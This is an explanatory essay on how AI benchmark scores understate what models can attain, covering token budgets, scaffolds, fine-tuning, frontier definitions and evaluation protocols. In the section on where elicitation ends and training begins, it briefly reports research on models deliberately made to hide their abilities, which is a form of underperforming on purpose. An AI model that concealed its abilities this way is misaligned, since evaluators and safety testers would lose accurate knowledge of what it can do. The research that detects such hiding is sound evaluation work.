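# Estimating the most an AI system can achieve when test scores understate it

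## Observed scores, attainable performance and the gap between them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the tasks to an AI model and report a single number, often the percentage it got right. Companies quote these numbers when they release a model, governments use them to judge how dangerous a model might be, and forecasters extrapolate from them. All of them want to know what the model can do, but a score measures only what it did on one occasion. A model that fails with a clumsy prompt and a short time limit may succeed with a better prompt, a few tools and more time. Estimating the most a model can achieve means reasoning from recorded scores to a level that perhaps none of them reached.

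### A score describes a model and its test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one OpenAI model at six levels of reasoning effort (roughly, how much the model thinks before it moves) and with two pieces of surrounding software. The standard software gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to write in its notes. Astra's best score with this software was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% with the alternative software, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories into summaries. Across all the reported results, the same model's scores on the same games ranged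 from 17.5% to 99.9%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,000.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to two features of the official software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells the model and had an incentive to look for settings that raise its score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later saw a large rise with Astra when it made the same kind of change.

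ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies on equal terms, so a plain shared interface makes sense. The 62.7% score is misleading only if someone reads it as the most that Astra can do.

Test conditions affect scores outside puzzle games too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, and concluded that benchmark scores are "protocol-dependent". Many evaluations allow a modest number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and a single submission, which they liken to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A model may then fail only because it hit one of these limits. Readers often cannot check whether this happened. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language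 models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only about a fifth of full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on or off. They argue that a claim about capability that doesn't explain how testers elicited it is a claim about one test configuration.

### Elicitation, and the most it can reach

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, after its main training is over. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and picking the best, and setting several copies of the model to criticise one another. Light fine-tuning, a little extra training aimed at the task, also counts. Many of the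 techniques depend on a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. ARC Prize's two pieces of software are scaffolds, though it calls them harnesses.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to the level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure. That level need not be the maximum. An evaluator studying how a customer-service bot performs in ordinary use should set it up as its users would, while one studying frontier capabilities should set up the model as well as possible.

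Attainable performance is the expected score a model would reach under the best elicitation within a stated elicitation budget. This budget is the tokens, money, attempts, tools and human effort that the evaluator allows. The definition needs a budget because a model that has unlimited attempts at a multiple-choice question, and is told after each one whether it was right, will find the answer by elimination.

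"Expected" means the average over repeated runs of the best set-up, so one lucky run isn't enough. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, favour testing what an agent can do at its best, but they similarly caution that a single success under their approach can show that a task is feasible and still be little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

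Estimates of attainable performance need a stated budget because scores change with the budget, by different amounts on different tests. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the allowance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from one million tokens to ten million, scores rose by about 12 points on average. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger increase added almost nothing. For this reason, they recommend reporting capability as a curve over computation. A single figure for attainable performance is one point on that curve and is hard to interpret without its budget.

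The elicitation gap, or shortfall, is attainable performance minus expected performance under the conditions actually used. It cannot be negative if the tester stayed within the budget, because attainable performance is the best expected under any conditions the budget allows, including those used. If the tester exceeded the budget, the score belongs to a different budget. For Astra, under a budget that permits either scaffold, the gap for the 62.7% score was roughly 37 points.

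### Three frontiers

People who write about "the frontier" of AI may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

One quantity to estimate is the frontier of a single model, meaning its best performance over all the ways of eliciting it within the budget. Safety thresholds should be checked against this figure. For example, if a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, that developer needs to know whether any set-up makes the attack possible, because a malicious user will try several and keep the one that works. The AI Security Institute gives this as a main reason for eliciting carefully, since weak testing may underestimate what skilled or malicious users could unlock. Kapoor and colleagues likewise hold that describing the frontier requires measuring best-case performance, with enough resources to get around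 incidental failures such as a rate limit or a web page that malfunctions.

Forecasters usually need to know the frontier at a given date, meaning the best that any model could do at that time. The number of models that cannot do a job doesn't affect when AI will first be able to do it. Gringras and Salahshoor define the frontier as the publicly available model with the highest rank on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark results. They find that the median paper tested models about 10 index points behind it. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. This definition works for an audit, but it is narrower than a forecaster would ideally want. It leaves out unreleased models, and because the index is based on observed scores, a badly elicited model may rank too low.

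The remaining meaning is the frontier at a given training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer with a fixed budget wants to know what score it can reach. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this from thousands of models with openly available weights. At 10^24 operations, they put attainable accuracy at about 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Their data come from a common testing pipeline, with no scaffold tuned to each model, so the models differ mainly in how their makers trained and refined them. The estimated frontier is therefore the best that current training recipes achieve under standard testing, and better elicitation of the same models might well exceed it.

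A small model with excellent elicitation can reach its own performance frontier yet remain far below the frontier for all models at that date. The leading model can score below its own frontier if nobody has yet tested it properly.

An average is the wrong statistic for each of these questions. If ten more laboratories test a single model carelessly, its average score falls, but the model is as dangerous as before. The average across models at a given date falls when companies release a batch of small, cheap ones, even if the best model improves that month. For training budgets, Zhang and colleagues point out that models of similar compute differ widely in their results because the later stages of training differ so much. The mean mixes good training recipes with poor ones, but a developer deciding what to spend intends to use a good one. Averages are useful for other questions, such as what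 a company's staff will typically get from a tool.

### Notation

A short equation holds these ideas together:

y = F − u + v

Here y is the observed score, F is the frontier, u is the shortfall and v is noise. The shortfall is zero or positive, so it can only lower the score. Noise is chance variation, such as a lucky guess or an unlucky random choice of words by the model. It is symmetric, meaning it is as likely to raise the score by a given amount as to lower it by that amount. When F is the frontier of a single model, u is the elicitation gap. When F is the frontier at a given date or level of compute, u also includes the distance between the tested model and the best one in its class.

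The equation departs from classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus an error that averages out to zero. Under that theory, the average over many tests approaches the true score. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) describes this as the unspoken assumption behind most AI benchmarks. Jo and Wilson think it fails for language models, because the wording of a question can shift results systematically, by up to 15 points in either direction in their experiments. Their remedy is to rephrase each question many times and average over the versions. This is sensible for estimating accuracy over the natural range of wordings. But an estimate of the frontier should exclude the shortfall caused by wordings that lower the model's score, and averaging would include it.

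Repeating a test under the same conditions reduces the noise but not the shortfall. The error bars on a benchmark score usually cover only the noise. NIST, the US standards agency, has used statistical models on the results of 22 language models to measure this sort of uncertainty more efficiently. That work is useful, but if the test set-up is poor, even a narrow interval will be centred on a score below what the system can achieve.

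The equation also works only if the score is valid. Kapoor and colleagues note that benchmarks can overstate ability, for example when test questions leak into the training data. Such inflation is neither a shortfall nor symmetric noise, so evaluators have to deal with it before using the equation.

A latent variable is a quantity that analysts cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. F and u are both latent, while y is observed.

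The logit scale converts percentages to numbers with no floor or ceiling. The logit of a proportion p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p / (1 − p). An accuracy of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1 logit, 88% is 2 and 95% is about 3. Adding or subtracting shortfalls and noise on this scale never produces a score above 100%. The scale also reflects that percentage points are harder to gain or lose near 0% and 100%. A drop of half a logit lowers a score of 50% by about 12 points and a score of 95% by about 3.

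The sigmoid curve converts a logit x back into a percentage with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). It is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Jo and Wilson adapt the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, which calculates the chance of a correct answer by subtracting the question's difficulty from a latent ability and taking the sigmoid of the result. An AI model whose ability equals the difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. Zhang and colleagues use a sigmoid to describe how attainable accuracy rises with the logarithm of training compute.

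A quantile is a level below which a chosen share of values falls. The 50% quantile is the median, and about 98 out of 100 scores lie below the 98% quantile. A high quantile describes the upper edge of a set of scores, so it is closer to the idea of a frontier than an average is.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's attainable accuracy on a 100-question test is 62%, or 0.5 logits. Many groups test the model, each with its own prompts and scaffold, and none of them knows its attainable accuracy.

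Noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, or about 5 percentage points at this level. Chance alone produces roughly that much variation when a model has a 62% probability of getting each of 100 questions right. The shortfalls follow a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.6 logits, which is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.6 and its left half folded onto the right. About two thirds of the groups fall short by less than 0.6 logits, and about one in twenty by more than 1.2, which would lower the expected score from 62% to 33% or less.

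The mean of this distribution is 0.6 × √(2/π), or 0.48 logits, so the average score is 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02 logits, or about 50%. An analyst who averages the scores underestimates the 62% frontier by about 12 points, and collecting a thousand more scores from the same kinds of groups would only make the analyst more confident in the 50% estimate. Using the highest score instead can overestimate the frontier, because with these numbers about one score in ten exceeds 62% by luck.

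## How far scores have fallen short in experiments

The shortfalls in the worked example were invented. To measure a real one, researchers test the same model under ordinary conditions and again under better ones. The difference between the scores is a minimum estimate of the shortfall, because the better conditions may not be the best possible. Researchers know the level they are trying to recover only when they test models with deliberately hidden abilities.

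In 2023 the evidence was mostly scattered results on single techniques. Davidson and colleagues (2023) gathered these results in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. The gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Developers have since trained several of the techniques, such as reasoning step by step, into the models themselves, so these figures are out of date and the remaining gap needs to be measured again.

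### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

McFadyen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) made the broadest recent measurement. They ran five benchmarks on six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. They also used AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests, which covered some other models.

In the main experiment, each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the history grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary, a technique called context compaction. The model could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it got only a neutral acknowledgement. Each model had five runs at each task in each condition. The researchers kept these methods simple to find a lower bound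 on what models can achieve with extra computation.

The table gives the average gains in percentage points. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions from many disciplines.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submission | Gain from ten short runs over one long run |
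|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap, so adding them across a row would count some successes twice. For HealthBench, the first gain is on the benchmark's own partial-credit scale, while the other two count an answer as a success if it beats the median score.

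Users might not see solve rates this high, because the study counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. A patient given ten pieces of medical advice probably can't pick out the right one the way a programmer can pick out working code with automatic tests.

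On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 9.3 points when they were not. The larger gain belongs in the elicitation gap only if the budget includes a person or program that can mark the answers. The comparison of ten short runs with one long run also depends on marking, because it counts a success if any of the ten is right. Selecting the best of many runs also creates statistical problems.

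### Where the curves flattened

The gains from larger budgets are hard to compare directly because the budgets grew by different factors, from 1.4 on TerminalBench to 10 on FrontierMath. Dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of that factor gives about 12 points per tenfold increase on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. The TerminalBench figure is rough because it extrapolates from a small increase, but scores on that benchmark clearly respond more to budget than scores on HealthBench do.

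The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench corresponds to the longest time limit on any of its tasks, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between one million and ten million tokens. This is consistent with the table because the two comparisons start from different budgets.

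McFadyen and colleagues called a model's score curve flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it was rising at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's set of 71 short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six flattened within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six flattened between the usual budget and the one tested. There was no clear pattern on SWE-Bench Pro.

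A flat curve can also have opposite causes. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cybersecurity exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently levelled off because it was too weak to get further, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview apparently did so because it had already completed most of the steps.

Some plateaus come from the testing software rather than the model. If the software stops every run after 50 turns or 15 minutes, the score will stop rising there however large the token budget is. Turn caps and timeouts can't explain the plateaus in the main experiment, because runs ended when the model was right, ran out of tokens or kept repeating itself, and the researchers repeated any run in which a call to the model timed out.

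The rule about repetition also limited the runs, though. A second, cheaper AI model compared the latest submissions, and the software ended the run if three or more in a row meant the same thing. This rule ended 92% to 100% of runs without feedback on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, no run without feedback used up its 10 million tokens. The HealthBench plateau therefore shows that models soon ran out of new answers under this scaffold. They might do better with a scaffold that pushed them towards a different approach or gave them medical references. McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether the cause is missing knowledge, the grader or the scaffold.

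Other evaluations usually report less about how they were run. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that had run these benchmarks and found that 69% did not report a token budget, 77% did not report a time limit and 93% did not report a cap on turns, though some of those tests may have had no such limits.

### Budgets and the apparent rate of progress

AISI had found an early sign of the problem in March 2026, in work with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the two organisations ran models on private cybersecurity tasks with much larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of tokens. AISI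 gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or a little over five points per doubling.

The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to determine the exact rates, and AISI could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Still, models from November 2025 onwards gained more from the extra budget than older ones did under the same kind of scaffold. If that holds in general, a low cap lowers every score but lowers the newest models' scores most, which makes progress look slower than it is.

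AISI later measured this effect with time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 80% probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in this horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by about three eighths. For frontier models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

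Long tasks explain much of the difference. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person, though with a lot of scatter. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are where a new model can show the most improvement over earlier ones. No model finished The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

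Task-level results from McFadyen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They split the improvement between generations into reach (how many tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how few tokens it uses on them). Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on five and efficiency on four. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The model with the best average is therefore not the best on every task, and the best results available at a given date, taken task by task, are somewhat better than those of any one model.

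### Scaffolds

Like a larger budget, better software around the model can raise scores, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But it made almost no difference in the best-known comparison on software tasks.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, usually runs them in one of two general-purpose scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the best-rated action. Sceptics suspected that models would do far better in commercial coding tools, because companies have worked hard on them. So METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Anthropic's Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and OpenAI's Codex.

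The analysis used the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how stable a result is. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR then raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed. Earlier trials with three other models had not shown major improvements either.

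This comparison has several limits. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user. METR's versions of the tools also had minor flaws, and a GPT-5 variant that OpenAI had trained for Codex might have done better in it. More importantly, both sides of the comparison had a decent scaffold, and they performed about equally well on these tasks. The comparison did not test how badly the models would have done with no tools at all.

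The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots predict real events and are scored relative to other forecasters. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with purpose-built scaffolds beat the same models without them by 5 to 11 points per question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was worth around nine months of model progress. A gain of 5 to 11 points corresponds to six to twelve months.

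These five bots had won a competition, so the typical scaffold presumably raised scores less. In the four earlier tournaments, the choice of model had mattered most, and simple bots built on leading models finished in the top five. The time developers said they had spent on their bots barely correlated with their scores, so effort is a poor measure of how good the elicitation was.

The gap in each of the three cases seems to depend on what the weaker set-up lacked. ARC Prize's standard software discarded reasoning that the model needed. Forecasting bots do better with wider research and repeated searches, which a basic bot doesn't do. METR's plain scaffolds already gave the models what they needed for most of its tasks, so more elaborate instructions could add little.

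### Fine-tuning

Prompts and scaffolds leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts its parameters, the numbers set during training, so it may bring out abilities that no prompt can. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how few parameters need adjusting. They measured how much full fine-tuning improved a model's performance, then trained only a few randomly chosen parameters of the original model to see how much of that improvement they could recover.

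Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered 50% of the gap at best, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Language models have billions of parameters, and a few dozen can hardly store a new skill, so much of the ability must have been in the model already. The share recovered rose with the number of trained parameters along a logistic curve, the S-shape introduced earlier, across different tasks, model families and sizes. These percentages measure how few parameters need training to close most of the gap, but not how many points the gap is worth.

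Some gains from fine-tuning do not belong in the elicitation gap, because enough training can teach a model something new, and the evaluator is then in effect measuring a different model. An evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone whether training taught the model an ability or drew out one it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a dormant ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data.

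*Bits That Count* proposes to distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one by measuring how much generalisable information, in bits, the model absorbs during training. Bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's maximum performance. If a handful of examples produces a large jump in score, the earlier score was probably far below what the model could do, and anyone else who can fine-tune the model could get the same jump with very little effort.

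### Old and weakly elicited models in published research

Most people learn what AI can do from published tests, where scores fall short for another reason. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and found 18,574. They distinguish between testing an old model, testing a weaker model when its maker already sold a better one, and failing to report the settings.

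The typical lag was about ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it grew by about four points a year. Its size is uncertain because most of the test dates are the audit's estimates, as few papers give them. Among the 746 papers that give the date and cover a model that has an index score, there was still a lag, but its median was only 3.5 points. Researchers who record dates may be more careful in general, or the estimated dates may be too late and exaggerate the lag.

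The audit estimates that about half of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of about the models tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some kind of diagnosis may be reading about a small, cheap model with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor note that such a finding may still hold for today's best models, and they did not rerun any of the tests to check.

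### Does anyone know the ceiling?

Every gap described so far is between two tested set-ups. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that single scores hide both capabilities and safety-relevant trends, because performance keeps rising as people spend more on longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents. He wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against computation and to plan for realistic heavy use. Taken further, his argument implies that nobody knows a current model's ceiling, because finding it would cost too much.

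At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run on its cybersecurity tasks cost only about $10, but running a hundred tasks five times each would cost $5,000 for a single model. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same few points, the cost grows exponentially as the score rises. Some tasks also need far more tokens. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

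By contrast, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds diminishing returns from using more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla grouped benchmark results by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best models in each group. For models from every half-year he examined, the gain per extra token shrank until scores stopped rising. The amount of training also mattered. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as models trained with about 10^25.

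Ruiloba Portilla's evidence about ceilings is weaker than it looks. Each band contains different models, so a flat line doesn't show what happens to one model as its budget grows. It may only mean that the models that used the most tokens were not the best ones. Several of the benchmarks consist of self-contained questions, on which a model may gain little from a tenth hour of work. He also finds that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally risen over time.

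A score can show diminishing returns while its ceiling remains unknown, because only a true plateau would reveal the ceiling. If each doubling of tokens adds five points, the thousandth token adds much more than the millionth, but the score keeps rising as long as the doubling continues. METR (2026), in a note on ways of measuring agents, says that agents' scores level off sooner than human workers' scores on most tasks today. It adds that the plateau score is undefined for a model whose curve never flattens.

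The same note quotes an old result for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, which solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. Gains from more tries seem to depend on having a way to check the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), also quoted there, found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing as the number of samples increased over four orders of magnitude, but that common methods of choosing an answer without an automatic checker stopped improving after several hundred samples.

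So Brown's worry seems right for long tasks whose results a program can check, such as coding and cybersecurity, and much less pressing for short questions without a checker. It also matters less for a safety threshold than it might seem, because a company that wants to know what an attacker could do with $10,000 can stop measuring at $10,000, even if scores would keep rising with more spending.

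### Why one correction factor does not fit

The experiments do not provide a standard number of points or logits to add to any published score. Calculated from the average scores of McFadyen and colleagues, the gain from the larger budget was about half a logit on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, about 0.06 on TerminalBench and about 0.01 on SWE-Bench Pro. The gain also varied widely between models on the same benchmark. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points with a margin of plus or minus 11.0, and the study used only 12 problems from that benchmark.

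An analyst also cannot work out the total shortfall by combining separate corrections for tools, reasoning and scaffolds. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate how much performance would remain if the losses multiplied. Nine weaknesses that each preserve 90% of performance would together leave 39%, and the factors they took or interpolated from public comparisons would leave about 12%. They present this as an illustration, because several of the factors come from comparisons in which the model also changed, and because one kind of elicitation can make up for the lack of another.

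The techniques interact strongly in these experiments. On all five main benchmarks, the newer models gained less from ten short runs than the older ones had, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A correction for repeated attempts fitted to the models of mid-2025 would therefore be too large for those of early 2026, and a correction for long runs fitted to the same older models would often be too small. Adding 12 points to every score would be about right for the average model on FrontierMath at a million tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro it would be about 40 times the gain produced by nearly doubling the budget.

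## Deciding what counts as achievable and collecting valid scores

No standard correction turns an ordinary score into an estimate of the frontier, so evaluators have to collect scores under better conditions. They first need to decide how much better those conditions should be.

### No maximum without a budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With an unlimited budget, the benchmark would be meaningless, because a short program that sent every possible string of symbols to the checker, in order of length, would eventually settle every problem that has a proof or disproof in Lean.

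The right budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 that elicitation effort should match a motivated bad actor's, but acknowledged that the right amount is still an open question. A company that spends $500 testing whether its model can carry out a cyberattack learns little about what a criminal group could do with the model for $50,000.

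The question is hard partly because bad actors, as the AI Security Institute points out, vary in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computation they can get. A single model therefore has a different frontier for each kind of attacker. Attackers' efforts also add up. If a thousand people each spend $100 on a different approach and the one who succeeds publishes the method, the relevant budget is closer to $100,000 than to $100. Attackers can also keep trying for as long as the model is available, while a pre-release test has to end.

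An attacker's budget is less useful to a forecaster who wants to know when AI will take over some kind of work. The forecaster would naturally compare the AI system's cost with a person's, but looking only at total spending can mislead. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why spending might grow. The system may be taking on larger tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a person, or it may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. Redwood uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second. Gains from inference scaling can't continue indefinitely, because the system eventually costs more than the worker.

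If a human worker costs $100 an hour, a flat cap of $10 per task gives the model 10% of the human cost on a one-hour task but only 0.5% on a twenty-hour one, so the model may fail the longer task because of the cap. Raising the cap on the longer task to $200 restores the 10%. Redwood would describe any resulting gain as doing larger tasks at the same level of effort.

Redwood expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which further gains become much more expensive. In fields where answers are easy to check, for example, each doubling of the task length a model can finish might take eight times the computation, which would quadruple its cost relative to a person's. A model that started at 5% of human cost would reach 20% after one doubling, 80% after two and 320% after three. Redwood's curves are illustrative and use invented data, but their early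 part fits AISI's finding that the minimum number of tokens rises roughly in line with human working time.

For forecasts about ordinary work, a budget set as a share of human cost is fairer to long tasks than a flat cap, and it has a natural upper limit. It suits safety testing less well, because an attacker who can't find an expert willing to help may be willing to pay several times an expert's wage to run a model.

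### Where elicitation ends and training begins

The evaluator also has to decide how much extra training the budget allows. Excluding all fine-tuning because it changes the model would miss real abilities. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) tried several techniques on models deliberately made to hide their abilities. Prompting recovered the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. They recommend fine-tuning wherever the evaluator has the access to do it.

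Counting all training after pretraining as elicitation would instead be too broad. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text and then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use loss as a shared limit on AI development.

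*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) sets out figures from that article that show how much the later stages matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal pretraining loss, yet they score 130, 133 and 140 on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a considerably lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

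If reinforcement learning counted as elicitation, the ten-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could look like a failure to test the older model well enough. But no user of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have closed that gap with a prompt or a scaffold, and closing it through training would have taken an effort similar to Anthropic's own. Nearly equal loss also doesn't prove that the three models share the same pretrained base. For most purposes, it is better to treat each release as a separate model with its own frontier.

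The budget can still include fine-tuning, with a stated limit on the examples and computation. The limit should depend on what the people in question can do. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, customers can fine-tune it only as far as the developer permits, unless somebody steals the weights. A large improvement after a small amount of training is better evidence of an existing ability than one after a long training run, for the reasons *Bits That Count* gives.

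### Collecting the scores

The AI Security Institute published its elicitation protocol in July 2025 because its teams had been using inconsistent methods and could not easily build on each other's results. The protocol is a checklist for designing and reporting experiments. Combining it with the lessons from the token budget experiments can produce a procedure for collecting scores that are usable in a frontier estimate.

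The evaluator begins by writing down the budget, including any fine-tuning it allows, before seeing any scores. This removes the temptation to extend the budget after a disappointing result or stop after a pleasing one. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing bodies, similarly advises outside evaluators to settle their objectives before designing a protocol and running elicitation experiments.

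Evaluators should next choose the prompt, tools and scaffold using a separate development set that does not count towards the score, freeze them, and only then run the test. If they try twenty prompts on the test questions and report the best result, part of the best prompt's lead is luck with those particular questions. AISI's checklist warns against this leakage and against differences between the development and test tasks. A scaffold tuned on ten-minute tasks may never have had to summarise a long history, and may fail when a test task takes a day.

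AISI's checklist also includes a baseline and a pilot study. The baseline is a run under ordinary conditions, which is needed to measure how much the elicitation added. A pilot can catch basic faults with little effort, such as a tool that returns nothing or a model that hasn't been told it has a command line.

The evaluator then runs the frozen set-up at several budgets, perhaps each three times the last, up to the limit. The resulting curve shows whether the score was still rising at the limit, as it was in many of the curves McFadyen and colleagues measured. Making one long run and reading off the score at intermediate points uses less compute, but it can give different scores if the model has been told its limit. A model told it has a million tokens may spend the first hundred thousand exploring, while one told it has only a hundred thousand would start on an answer sooner.

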